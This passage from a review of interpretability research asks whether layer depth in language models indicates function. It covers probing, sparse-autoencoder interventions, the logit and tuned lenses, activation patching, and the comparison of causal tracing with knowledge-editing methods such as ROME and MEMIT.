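Diera and Scherp also swapped the two words in each hypernym and hyponym pair, and swapped the correct label to match. A probe that tracks the direction of the relation should do equally well on both versions. At the best layer, accuracy fell by 7 to 9 points for hypernymy and by 24 to 29 points for hyponymy, and the best layer often changed. Since swapping the words can change the best layer, small differences between the best layers for different relations mean very little.

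The team used *sparse autoencoders* to examine components within each layer. These networks are trained to rewrite an activation vector as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. For each relation and layer, the team selected the features with the largest weights in a probe, fewer than 1% of the 32,768 in the dictionary. They then injected these features into unrelated pairs or deleted them from pairs that had the relation. In Llama, injection raised the share of pairs that the probe assigned to the target relation by 66 to 79 percentage points, and deletion changed the probe's output from correct to incorrect in 24% to 62% of cases. In GPT-2, the figures were at most 9 points and 14%. Randomly chosen features had less than a tenth of the effect.

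Deletion also affected hypernymy and hyponymy differently, although they are the two most closely related relations. In Llama, it reduced the probe's preference for the correct relation about five times as much for hyponymy as for hypernymy, while injection worked about equally well for both. Diera and Scherp infer that the model encodes hypernymy redundantly and hyponymy in a compact set of features. If so, the model stores two versions of one relation differently, even though their centres of mass are nearly the same. Counting the features that two relations share would test functional proximity more directly, but the analysis doesn't include such a count.

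These interventions change only a probe's answer, but Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) changed what models output in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*. They grouped features that activate together into components for concepts, such as a country, and for relations, such as "capital city". Ablating a component changed the output in predictable ways, and manipulating a concept and a relation together produced answers that combined both changes. They report that most concept components came from the first layer, while the more abstract relation components mostly came from later ones. This pattern fits the proxy poorly, because a country and the "capital city" relation tend to lie far apart even though they have to interact to produce an answer. The group concentrated in later layers also includes relations that have little to do with each other,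 such as finding a capital and choosing a language for a translation.

### Syntax and meaning in the same layers

Researchers studying BERT had trouble separating syntax from semantics, because a probe for one can rely on information about the other. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (Acevedo, Laio and Baroni, 2026) addresses this with matched sentences, mainly in DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters. The study pairs each of about 2,000 short sentences with a paraphrase and with a "syntax twin", which has the same sequence of parts of speech but an unrelated meaning. For example, the syntax twin of "He wrote a long letter yesterday" is "I met a famous person once".

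To compute their similarity score at a given layer, they find each original sentence's nearest neighbour among the originals, check how near the matching sentences are to each other in the second set, and then repeat this in the other direction. The score is essentially 1 if the nearest neighbours always match, and 0 if the two arrangements are unrelated, since the neighbour's counterpart is then halfway down the list on average. With 2,000 sentences, a score of 0.7 corresponds to an average rank of about 300, so even a high score allows for a fairly loose match.

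Syntax twins scored above 0.7 at every layer when the team represented each sentence by joining the vectors of its last few tokens end to end. Averaging the vectors, which discards word order, lowered the score, but it stayed above 0.4 at every layer. Paraphrases scored low in the early layers and high in the middle ones, with no clear drop until the last layer. This difference makes sense because most words have one usual part of speech, so syntax twins can resemble each other from the start. Paraphrases use different words, which the model has to combine before the shared meaning can emerge.

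To separate syntax from meaning, Acevedo and colleagues computed two average vectors, called *centroids*, for each sentence. For syntax, they averaged the vectors of all the other sentences with the same part-of-speech sequence. Those sentences vary in meaning, so their average should mostly retain the shared syntax. For meaning, they averaged the vectors of the sentence's translations into six languages, including Arabic and Turkish. They then removed the sentence vector's component along one of the centroids, much as amnesic probing deletes a direction. As a control, they repeated the removal with another sentence's centroid.

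Removing the meaning centroid greatly reduced the similarity of paraphrases, mostly in the central layers. It barely affected the similarity of syntax twins, no more than removing a randomly chosen meaning centroid did. Removing the syntax centroid also made paraphrases less similar, but by a smaller amount. The paper concludes that syntax is easier to isolate than meaning, which fits the view of some linguists that syntax is autonomous.

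A second test complicates that conclusion. At the best layer, a probe identified the part-of-speech sequence with 85% accuracy. Removing the syntax centroid reduced this to 10%, while removing the meaning centroid left it at 85%. The test for meaning was how often the correct paraphrase was among the three sentences most similar to the original. This happened 85% of the time with both centroids intact, 66% without the meaning centroid, and 90% without the syntax centroid. Removing syntax therefore improves this measure of meaning but worsens the other.

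On both measures, the central layers hold strong syntactic and semantic signals, and an experimenter can remove much of the semantic signal while leaving the syntactic one mostly intact. This counts against the second half of the proxy claim, that computations at similar depths are related. However, the separation is incomplete, and the two centroids together account for at most about 40% of the squared length of the vectors in these layers. The sentences are also short, with no more than ten words each.

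### Profiles that rise, dip and recover

Acevedo and colleagues broadly reproduced their results in two smaller models, but in one, Gemma 3 12B, paraphrase similarity rose earlier and then dipped. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) reports similar dips across several models and tasks. The study tested Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, with and without instruction tuning, and two models trained to produce embeddings (vectors for comparing texts by meaning).

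Their main test uses an original sentence, a paraphrase, and a distractor that shares many of the original's words but not its meaning. A layer succeeds if the original and the paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor. When the team averaged the vectors over tokens, success often rose through the early layers, fell in the middle and recovered in later layers. They found the same dip, at about 40% to 60% of the model's depth, when they used each layer's vectors to classify texts and pairs of texts, retrieve documents and rate sentence similarity. In the embedding models, performance over this range was closer to flat.

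Rizwan and colleagues also trained probes to identify the input token. These too did worst in the middle layers, then partly recovered. Both kinds of information become harder to read at about the same depth, so the dip does not appear to mark a point where information about words gives way to information about meaning.

A single number describes such a profile badly. The peak captures only one of the two high points, and the centre of mass can fall in the dip between them, where the layers are least useful for the task. Diera and Scherp's centres cluster around a relative depth of 0.5, in the middle of that dip, although their study used different models and tasks.

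Tasks with similar purposes also did not always have similar profiles. Retrieval means finding relevant documents in a collection, and reranking means ordering a given list of candidates by relevance. Retrieval showed the valley, while performance on reranking was almost constant with depth. The curve for retrieval was shaped more like the curve for sorting texts into categories.

Double peaks also appear at other depths. *I have been poking around with LLMs, and I found some results*, a forum post, reports that in Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, the representation of relations between two items, and of analogies among four, peaks at layers 12 to 16 and again at layers 25 to 33. Both models have 80 layers, so both peaks are in the first half, and the dip between them comes well before the one that Rizwan and colleagues describe. DeepSeek-V3 has high paraphrase similarity in its central layers.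 The results may differ because the models differ or because the tests do. A test with a distractor that shares the original's words is harder than one that uses only a paraphrase.

### Difficulty as a rival explanation

If difficulty affects depth, two tasks can be at similar depths because they are equally hard, and related tasks can be far apart because one is harder. Jin, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes at every layer of nine models from the Gemma, LLaMA and Qwen families, with between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters, using nine yes-or-no datasets on facts, emotion and reasoning. The main claim of their paper, *Exploring Concept Depth*, is that probes can read easy concepts in shallow layers but complex ones only in deeper layers, if at all. A similar concern applies to the logit lens.

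The three factual datasets are the most useful to compare, because the task in each is to judge whether a statement is true. Accuracy on Cities, which contains statements about where cities are, rose sharply and then stayed high. On CommonClaim, which covers general knowledge, it levelled off in the early layers. On CounterFact, it improved slowly and needed deeper layers. The paper illustrates both Cities and CounterFact with the same sentence, "The city of Tokyo is in Japan", so even very similar statements can have different depth profiles.

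However, Jin and colleagues partly define difficulty by depth. They class a dataset as easy if probes do well on it in the early or middle layers, so it is unsurprising that probes can read easy datasets early. They also measured difficulty independently by asking three models the questions directly, and the two rankings don't fully agree. The models averaged 65% on CommonClaim and 66% on detecting sarcastic headlines, which are both classed as easy, but 70% on StrategyQA (questions that need several steps of reasoning) and 71% on CounterFact, which are both classed as complex. Probe accuracy on the two reasoning datasets also tended to peak in the middle layers and then fall, so the hardest tasks weren't always easiest to read near the final layer.

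A small experiment in the appendix avoids the circularity. The team put a meaningless string, "aaa" or "bbb", in front of each input and probed Gemma 2B again on movie reviews and sarcastic headlines. The question and the correct answer stayed the same, but probe accuracy levelled off at a later layer. Reducing the model's weights to 8-bit precision had a similar effect. The same capability can therefore appear at different depths. It is unclear how large the effect is elsewhere. Diera and Scherp's relations differed a lot in difficulty, but their peaks followed no consistent order.

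Probes can also fail altogether or succeed through a surface cue, and both affect the shape of a profile. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (McGovern, Craig and colleagues, 2026) probed Llama 3 models for parallels between stories that illustrate the same proverb and between matching phrases in Augustine's Latin sermons. The paper scored how well a probe ranked the true parallels above other candidates, with 1 as a perfect score. The score for stories was between 0.33 and 0.35 at every layer, while the score for sermons rose from about 0.73 in the first layers to about 0.94 around layers 8 and 9.

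A baseline that used only the distance between two phrases in the sermon scored 0.98, better than any probe, so the rising curve may largely reflect how well each layer encodes closeness in the text. The flat curve for stories comes from probes that did poorly at every layer, so it reveals little about where the model would represent the parallel if it represented it well. The two curves are therefore weak evidence that the model spreads narrative structure across its layers and computes rhetorical structure halfway up.

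## Reading answers early with the logit lens

The logit lens uses the model's own output step instead of a trained probe, so a task's depth is the layer at which its answer can be read as a word. The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced the method in 2020, after finding that readings from successive layers of GPT-2 converge fairly steadily on the model's final prediction.

### Stopping the model early

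The procedure starts with the residual stream $x_\ell$ after layer $\ell$, at the position where the model has to predict the next token. The researcher applies the model's final normalisation, which rescales the vector, and multiplies the result by the output matrix $W_U$ to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_\ell = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(x_\ell)\big).$$

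The logit lens shows what the model would predict at a given layer if all the remaining layers added nothing to the residual stream. At the last layer, this is the model's actual prediction.

Suppose a 32-layer model has only two words to choose from, and we ignore the normalisation. After layer 20, "Paris" has a score of 1 and "Lyon" has a score of 2, so the lens gives "Lyon" a probability of 73%. The remaining layers add 4 to "Paris" and 1 to "Lyon", and the model predicts "Paris" with a probability of 88%. Those layers may have been able to raise "Paris" only because layer 12 had already stored the fact that the country is France, in a direction that affects neither word's score. The lens would not show that step. It can also show a word that the model isn't using, as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out.

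### Translating between layers

The logit lens assumes that every layer stores information in the format the output step requires, and in some models this assumption fails badly. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) report in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that the method does poorly at producing plausible predictions from GPT-Neo, BLOOM and OPT 125M. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top prediction at more than half the layers is often the input token.

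The lens is also biased towards some words. Belrose and colleagues averaged the probability it gives each word over many positions, and compared this with the average in the model's final output. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two distributions differed by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By comparison, the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differ by only 0.0068 bits, even though the larger model has 75 times as many parameters. The bias matters for comparisons of depth because an answer that the lens underrates will seem to arrive late, whatever the task.

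Their *tuned lens* corrects the bias by learning a translation for each layer:

$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(x_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell x_\ell + b_\ell).$$

The matrix $A_\ell$ converts that layer's format into the final one, and the vector $b_\ell$ approximates what the remaining layers add on average. Both are trained to make the reading match the model's final probabilities as closely as possible. Because the target is the model's own output, including its mistakes, training rewards the lens less than an ordinary probe for learning the task independently. The lens also relies on information that the model uses. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the directions whose removal most changed the tuned lens's reading also tended to be those whose removal most changed the model's output, with a rank correlation of 0.89.

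A translation learned for one layer usually works on nearby layers with only a small loss of accuracy. Neighbouring layers therefore store information in similar formats, which would make them look alike through a lens even if they performed unrelated tasks.

The choice of lens can greatly change a task's apparent depth. Belrose and colleagues defined a prompt's *prediction depth* as the number of layers after which the top prediction stops changing. They expected Pythia 12B's predictions to settle at deeper layers for questions it had learned late in training. On all 11 tasks they reported, prediction depth measured with the tuned lens was positively correlated with how late the model learned a question. On one of these tasks, spotting duplicate questions, the correlation was 0.59 with the tuned lens but −0.34 with the logit lens. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026)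 reports that switching to a tuned lens made a circuit visible six layers earlier.

The tuned lens has its own weakness, which comes from its training. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes the criticism that it tends to skip to the final answer when a problem has unstated intermediate steps. A reading of "Paris" at layer 12 might mean that the stream contains "Paris", or that it contains "France" and the translation has learned what usually follows. The logit lens is cruder, but its reading is easier to interpret because it shows only whether the answer is already in output form.

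### Family stories with two to ten steps

Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) chose the logit lens for this reason in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, which tests whether harder problems take more layers. The models have to complete short family stories. In a two-step story, Ana might have a son called Luis, who has a sister called Eva. The story then ends with "Therefore, Eva is Ana's", and the model has to supply "daughter". The longest stories chain ten relations. The answer is always one of 14 family words, each a single token, so the model has to solve the problem in one pass through its layers. The team wrote 100 stories of each length and studied 29 pretrained models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Qwen and Llama families, with 12 to 48 layers and up to 14 billion parameters.

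In every model, the lens gave family words a high probability from about two-thirds of the way up the layers. This happened earliest in Phi-4 and latest in the Qwen2.5 models. But "Therefore, Eva is Ana's" calls for a family word however long the story is, so a model could give family words a high probability without working out any of the relations.

Accuracy is more informative about the reasoning. In most of the smaller models, it began to rise at the same layer for stories of every length. These models also did poorly at every length, so that layer may only be where they begin to guess among family words. In some of the larger models, including Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4-Reasoning, accuracy began to rise several layers earlier for short stories than for long ones. Depth therefore reflected difficulty in the models that were better at the task. The answer could also become less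 readable in later layers. Phi-4-Reasoning reached up to 50% accuracy on ten-step stories at intermediate layers but only 10% at the last layer, where its top prediction was often a blank line, perhaps because it was trained to expect a different prompt format.

Curth and colleagues then used activation patching to trace information through some of the models. They changed one relation in a story so that the model's answer changed, then restored the original activation at a single token and layer. If restoring the changed word's activation at layer 15 brings back the original answer, later tokens haven't yet received all the information they use from that word. If restoring the final token's activation at layer 20 brings back the original answer, the information has reached the final token by that layer.

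In longer stories, information generally left the relation words at earlier layers. On average, it also began to reach the final token earlier, although this second effect disappeared in stories with a wider mix of relations. So in a longer story, the model can start moving information earlier even though the answer becomes readable later. Measuring only the layer where the answer becomes readable would miss this earlier movement.

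The two measurements differ most clearly in models that the team trained further on the stories. They trained GPT-2 and Pythia models either by adjusting every weight or by using LoRA, a method that makes small adjustments, here only to the attention weights. All the models learned the task. After LoRA training, the answers became readable at about the same depth as before, and at similar depths for short and long stories. But patching showed that these models spread the work over more layers for longer, harder stories, an effect that was not visible with the lens alone.

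Training all the weights made family words readable at much earlier layers, especially in larger models, so the family task does not require the usual two-thirds depth. Accuracy now rose at later layers for longer stories than for shorter ones. The training also destroyed the models' ability to predict ordinary text. Curth and colleagues suggest that differences in training put different pressure on the residual stream to stay aligned with the output vocabulary.

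### Function words, facts and multiple choice

The family stories vary the difficulty of one task. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) used the tuned lens to compare different kinds of words and tasks in GPT-2 XL, Pythia 6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. They recorded the first layer at which the lens ranked the model's final prediction highest.

In Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B, which both have 32 layers, determiners such as "the" first became the top-ranked prediction at around layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives did so closer to layer 20. One-token answers to factual questions became the top prediction at about layer 15 in Pythia and layer 20 in Llama. When an answer had several tokens, its first token did so at about layer 25 in both models. Gupta and colleagues conclude that models use more depth for more complex predictions.

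Word frequency complicates that conclusion. At Pythia's first layer, more than 75% of the top readings were among the ten most common tokens, compared with about a third of the model's final predictions, and later layers changed around 80% of these early readings. If the early reading is "the" almost regardless of the text, the correct answer will appear early whenever it is "the". Names that fit in one token are also usually common, so frequency may explain part of the gap between short and long factual answers.

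The lens itself could be producing the common words, because they are its best guess when it can't extract anything useful from an activation. Gupta and colleagues tested this by retraining a lens with the influence of "the" on training cut by a factor of 1,000. "The" was still the second most common early reading. This makes a simple training artefact less likely, but it doesn't show that the early layers are processing grammar, since "the" is also a good default guess.

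Three-token answers such as "New York City" are a difficult case for depth as a proxy, because parts of the same fact can become readable 15 layers apart. In Pythia, the first token of such an answer became the logit lens's top prediction at about layer 27, the second at layer 20 and the third at layer 12. The model predicts each token with the earlier ones already in its input, so after "New York" there is little left to work out. The second token of a recalled fact appears at about the same depth as an ordinary noun. Readout depth follows the remaining uncertainty more closely than the capability involved.

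The opposite problem occurs in tasks with fixed answer options, where unrelated tasks have similar profiles. Gupta and colleagues tested exam questions with answers A to D, the sentiment of film reviews, logical inference between sentences, and paraphrase detection. In each task, the valid options rose to the top ranks, usually in the first half of the model, and later layers determined which one ranked first. Exam knowledge and film sentiment have little in common, but the prompts for both restrict the answer to a short list.

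The team also copied the activation at the answer position from a sentiment question into an exam question, at the same layer. The model still answered with a letter when they did this at an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they did it at a later one. By that later layer, the activation already carried the type of answer, and the remaining layers passed it on even though the prompt was an exam question. The depth of this switch matched the tuned lens's estimate in three of the models. In Llama 3 8B, the lens placed the switch too late because words such as "neutral" were competing with the valid options.

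### When readout hides the computation

Every task that ends in a word has to put its answer into output form, whatever computation came before. Let $c$ be the layer at which a model finishes working out an answer, and $m$ the layer at which it begins to put answers into a form that the logit lens can read. In a simplified model, the readout depth is

$$r = \max(c, m).$$

If $m = 21$, a task that finishes at layer 10 and another that finishes at layer 18 both become readable at layer 21, even though they finish eight layers apart. A task that finishes at layer 24 becomes readable at layer 24, so the lens can identify the finishing layer only for tasks that finish after layer 21.

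This model fits the results from the retrained family-story models quite well. LoRA left $m$ roughly where it was, and the lens showed little difference between short and long stories. Training all the weights lowered $m$, and the difference appeared. That training also changed the computation, so this isn't a clean test, but it shows why tasks whose answers become readable at the same layer under the logit lens may be computed in different layers.

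*Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* (2026) supports the same conclusion by comparing probes with the logit lens in 18 models, using mythological figures and motifs from ten cultures. In every model, correct answers became readable through the lens only at a relative depth of 0.88 to 0.97. Probes could find cultural information earlier, and the depth at which they best identified the culture varied more between model families. Greek and Roman answers became readable through the lens first, but those for the other eight cultures followed only about 1.3 layers later on average, scaled to a 32-layer model.

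The *Jacobian lens* gives a more detailed view of the change near the end. Like the tuned lens, it uses a matrix for each layer, but it computes that matrix by measuring how small changes in the stream affect the final layer at the current and later positions, averaged over 1,000 prompts. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes its use on Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the model was prompted to count to five and introspect, intermediate layers gave readings such as "halfway", "done" and "thoughts", none of which was the next word. In the last few layers, the readings switched to the predicted next token. A late reading can therefore mostly reflect the next word, even when earlier layers held concepts that tell us more about the task.

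Interventions can also work many layers before the readout. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) studied 12 tasks, including antonyms, capitals and past tenses, in six models. For each task, he averaged the activations on prompts with worked examples and subtracted the average on prompts without them. Adding the resulting *function vector* to a prompt without examples often made the model perform the task. This worked best at layers 2 to 8, while answers became readable with the logit lens only at layers 28 to 32.

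The gap of 20 or more layers doesn't mean that the models finished the tasks by layer 8. All the later layers can still act on an early intervention, and Nadaf took his main lens readings from prompts without the added vector. He also applied the lens after adding the vector. For the tasks where steering worked but the lens had failed, the readings barely changed in Llama and Gemma, even though the models now gave the right answers. In Mistral, the readings changed substantially, so the same successful intervention can make an answer readable at intermediate layers in one model but not in another.

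### Separating shared readout from shared computation

A better test would keep the answer the same and vary how the model reaches it. For example, three prompts could all lead to "Paris". One asks for the capital of France, another asks where the Eiffel Tower is, and the third contains a repeated list of random words, so the model only has to copy "Paris" from earlier in the list. The two geography prompts plausibly share some computation that copying doesn't need. If "Paris" becomes readable at the same layer in all three, a common readout is enough to explain it. If it becomes readable at the same layer for the two geography prompts but at a different layer for the copying prompt, even after the prompts are matched for difficulty, then depth carries some information about how the model reached the answer.

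The reverse test would keep the fact and change the form of the answer. A model could be prompted to name the capital of France, choose it from options labelled A to D, or judge whether "Paris" is correct. If readout depth changes with the form of the answer but barely with the fact, the lens is mainly measuring answer format. Replacing "Paris" with a translation or a less common name would test the bias towards particular words. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) offers a way to examine that bias more closely by splitting a word's lens score into contributions from features that several words share. The plain lens gives "bug" one score for both the insect and the software fault, so two tasks can have the same reading even when the word means something different in each.

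Neither test would establish that the model uses the same components. That requires intervening before the answer becomes readable. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) does this in transformers that reuse their layers, pairing lens readings with changes to the activations. In the Paris example, a researcher could disable the components that matter most for naming the capital and measure how much worse the model does on the other two prompts. If the Eiffel Tower question shares computation with naming the capital, it should be harmed more than copying. If disabling early components harms only the original task, while disabling late ones harms all three about equally, the tasks share little more than the last steps of producing a word.

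## Where factual recall happens, and whether edits confirm it

Researchers have assigned a depth to factual recall both by tracing which layers matter when a model recalls a fact and by editing the weights of particular layers to try to change the fact. If both methods pointed to the same layer, that would be good evidence that the fact's depth is meaningful. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, found that the two methods agreed on average. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, then checked individual facts and found almost no agreement.

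### Tracing one fact

Meng and colleagues' method, *causal tracing*, is a form of activation patching that runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". In the first run, the model predicts "Seattle", and the researcher saves all the activations. In the second, the researcher adds random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" before they enter the first layer, which removes much of the information about which building the prompt names. The third run starts with the same noise, but the researcher restores the saved activation at one token and one layer, then lets the rest of the model run as usual. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, the restored activation carried information that the model uses to answer. The score is called the *indirect effect*:

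$$\text{IE} = P(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noise, activation restored}) - P(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noise}).$$

The team traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model, completed correctly. The noise reduced the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring the residual stream helped most in two places. One was the last token of the prompt in the last layers, which is unsurprising because the model is about to produce the answer there. The other was the last token of the subject (the end of "Needle"), with a peak at layer 15. Restoring the single vector at that peak recovered 8.7 percentage points, almost half of what the noise had removed, although a figure in the paper's appendix implies about 6.5.

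The team restored the outputs of MLP blocks and attention blocks separately to find out which were responsible. At the last subject token, the MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and the attention outputs only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt. The team also restored the stream at the subject token while keeping the later MLP outputs there in their noisy state. Restoring the lowest layers then had little effect, but restoring higher layers still worked. So the stream in the lowest layers doesn't yet contain the subject information needed for the prediction, and the MLPs in the middle layers add it.

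### A peak ten layers wide

The MLP peak at layer 17 is less precise than it looks, because each plotted point covers ten layers, about a fifth of the model. Restoring one MLP's output had almost no effect, so Meng and colleagues restored ten in a row, from four layers below the plotted layer to five above it. The peak therefore means that restoring the MLP outputs of layers 13 to 22 together had the largest effect.

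A window this wide can hide real differences in depth. Suppose for simplicity that the effects of single layers add up, so that the score plotted at layer $\ell$ is

$$W(\ell) = \sum_{j=-4}^{5} c_{\ell+j},$$

where $c_i$ is the contribution of layer $i$. If only layer 17 contributes, the score is equally high at every plotted layer from 12 to 21, and small random differences decide where the peak falls. Two facts that rely on layers several steps apart could easily appear to peak at the same layer, or in the wrong order.

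Window width also affects where peaks can appear. Hase and colleagues traced facts in GPT-J, which has 28 layers, and found that narrower windows moved many peaks towards the first and last layers. They attribute this mainly to windows being cut off at the ends of the model. With a width of ten, the score for layer 1 covers only layers 1 to 5, while layer 5's covers layers 1 to 10, so layer 5 has an advantage regardless of which fact is traced.

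The average over 1,000 facts hides further variation. When Meng and colleagues chose the best MLP window separately for each fact, restoring it raised the probability of the right answer to 23.6% on average, close to the original 27.0%. Restoring the best window and token for the facts as a group raised it only to 15.0%. Choosing the highest of many noisy scores exaggerates the effect, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the most important window for a fact often differs from the best one for the group. The most important token sometimes differs too, as when GPT-2 XL recalls who makes Windows Media Player and the important token is "Windows" rather than the end of the name.

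Hase and colleagues found a wide spread in GPT-J as well. For many of the 652 facts they traced, the effect peaked at layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, although the usual editing methods target layers 4 to 9. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) repeated causal tracing on different types of information and found a less stable pattern than the original paper described. MLP effects could peak at layers 30 to 35, later than attention effects.

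### From tracing to editing

Meng and colleagues proposed that MLPs in the middle layers detect a subject and add facts about it to the residual stream, and that attention in higher layers copies those facts to the last token. They tested this with an editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which treats the output matrix $W$ of one MLP as a lookup table. A key vector $k$ stands for the subject, and multiplying it by $W$ retrieves a value. ROME changes $W$ so that the key for "Space Needle" retrieves a new value, chosen to make the model say that the Space Needle is in Paris, while changing the values for other keys as little as possible.

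In tests at different layers and tokens of GPT-2 XL, ROME edits worked best at the last subject token, and they carried over best to paraphrases of the prompt at the 18th layer, close to the tracing peak. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) introduced MEMIT, a later method that spreads each edit over several layers. The paper compared five sets of layers and found that edits to late MLPs, where tracing effects are low, worked considerably worse. It took this as confirmation that tracing had found the right region.

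But both comparisons rely on averages, which can agree even if tracing is useless for individual facts. Suppose edits always work best at layer 6, and slightly more facts have their tracing peak there than at any other layer. The two average curves would both peak at layer 6, but tracing would give the wrong layer to edit for every fact whose tracing peak is elsewhere.

Meng and colleagues also conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store any fact equally well. If so, a successful edit at layer 18 doesn't show that the original fact was stored there. Depth within the middle range also would not indicate what a fact is about, which would weaken the case for using depth as a proxy for functional proximity.

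### Editing 652 facts one at a time

Hase and colleagues reasoned that if editing works best where a model stores a fact, then facts with a strong tracing effect at layer 6 should be easier to edit at layer 6 than facts with a weak one. They traced each of their 652 facts with a window of five MLPs, then used ROME to edit it at nine different layers, one at a time. The facts came from CounterFact, Meng and colleagues' dataset, which pairs each true answer with a false one to insert. The main measure of success was the *rewrite score*, the increase in the false answer's probability as a share of the largest possible increase:

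$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}.$$

At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13, so facts that seemed to be stored there were slightly harder to edit there. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero.

The team then used regression to measure how much of the variation in rewrite scores each factor explained. The choice of layer for ROME to edit explained 94.7% of it, and the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%. A regression with both factors, that let the influence of tracing vary by layer, explained 94.8%, so tracing added only 0.1 percentage points to what the choice of layer already explained.

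Inserting a false answer may simply be the wrong kind of edit to compare with tracing. Hase and colleagues therefore tried four other tasks, which they illustrate with the prompt "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in":

- *Tracing reversal* makes the model give the answer it gave when noise hid the subject.
- *Fact erasure* makes "Spain" less likely.
- *Fact amplification* makes "Spain" more likely.
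- *Fact forcing* makes the model answer "Spain" even when noise hides the subject, which matches causal tracing most closely.

They also compared four editing methods: ROME, MEMIT over five layers, fine-tuning one layer, and fine-tuning five layers. Fine-tuning is ordinary further training, here limited to small changes. The table shows how many more percentage points of variation were explained when the tracing effect was considered along with the choice of layer.

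| Editing task | Fine-tuning, 1 layer | Fine-tuning, 5 layers | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a false answer | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Tracing reversal | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Fact erasure | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Fact amplification | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Fact forcing | 2.7 | 3.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

Tracing added the most with fact forcing and five-layer fine-tuning, where it raised the explained share by 3.2 points, from 63.4% to 66.6%. Fact forcing has little practical use, and even for that task a researcher would do better to ignore the tracing result and always edit an early-to-middle layer. Tracing added at most 0.3 points for erasing a fact, although that task might seem to depend most on knowing where the fact is.

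One possible explanation is that models store part of each fact in every layer. To test this, Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis on the 74 facts with the most concentrated tracing effects, where at most three layers besides the peak had an effect at least half as large, and the results hardly changed. They also reached the same conclusion with GPT-2 XL, with a second dataset, and with a different method of locating facts, which sets activations to zero instead of restoring them.

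They suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do". An edit at layer 5 could then override information that the model would normally add at layers 16 to 20. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) offers some support by tracing the Space Needle fact in Pythia 12B. Restoring activations had similar effects across broad groups of layers, with no clear trend within a group, which the paper interprets as redundancy. The evidence is limited to one fact, and to one model because the five smaller Pythia models gave "Seattle" almost no probability even without noise.

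Hase and colleagues see a problem with their own explanation, since later layers need the right input from earlier ones. They cite a 2021 study of BERT by Sumu Zhao and colleagues as evidence that swapping layers badly damages a model, but Meng and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that layers can be swapped with little effect.

### How far localisation survives

Defenders of localisation could object that the regression gave tracing little to explain. ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so much of the 94.7% probably reflects the difference between the last layer and all the others. A fairer figure is the share of the remaining variation that tracing explains:

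$$\frac{R^2_{\text{both}} - R^2_{\text{layer}}}{1 - R^2_{\text{layer}}}.$$

This is about 2% for inserting a false answer with ROME and about 9% for the best case of fact forcing. Hase and colleagues also measured how well edits carried over to paraphrases. With ROME, the choice of layer explained only 27.9% of the variation in that measure, and tracing explained just 2.4 points more, or about 3% of the remainder. The objection is fair, but these results still show little connection between tracing and editing.

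Another defence is that tracing still helps with broader choices. Hase and colleagues accept that it drew attention to the last subject token, and ROME works better there on average. Tracing may also help researchers avoid the last layers. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compared layers chosen by tracing with the last three layers of Gemma 3. The traced layers scored higher on one measure of how well edits generalise (75.0 against 70.9), but lower on one measure of how well they leave other answers unchanged (17.4 against 19.8). Even if the traced layers had clearly done better, that would have been little evidence about finer differences in depth, because the last few layers are a weak baseline.

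The best defence of the tracing results, which Hase and colleagues themselves propose, is that tracing and editing measure different things. Tracing is a search for activations that carry information about a fact during a run, while editing is a search for weights that change the answer when altered. A poor match between them therefore doesn't refute the tracing results. But a successful edit can't confirm them either, so anyone who accepts this defence loses the evidence that made the original localisation claim so persuasive.

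The link may also be stronger elsewhere, because Hase and colleagues tested only short factual prompts and models with up to 6 billion parameters. However, developers of editing methods have since moved away from tracing. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025) applies MEMIT to layers 2 to 4 in GPT-J, which were chosen by trial and error and are near the bottom of the usual range or below it. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) cites several studies from 2025 in which editing deeper components worked better than editing early MLPs.

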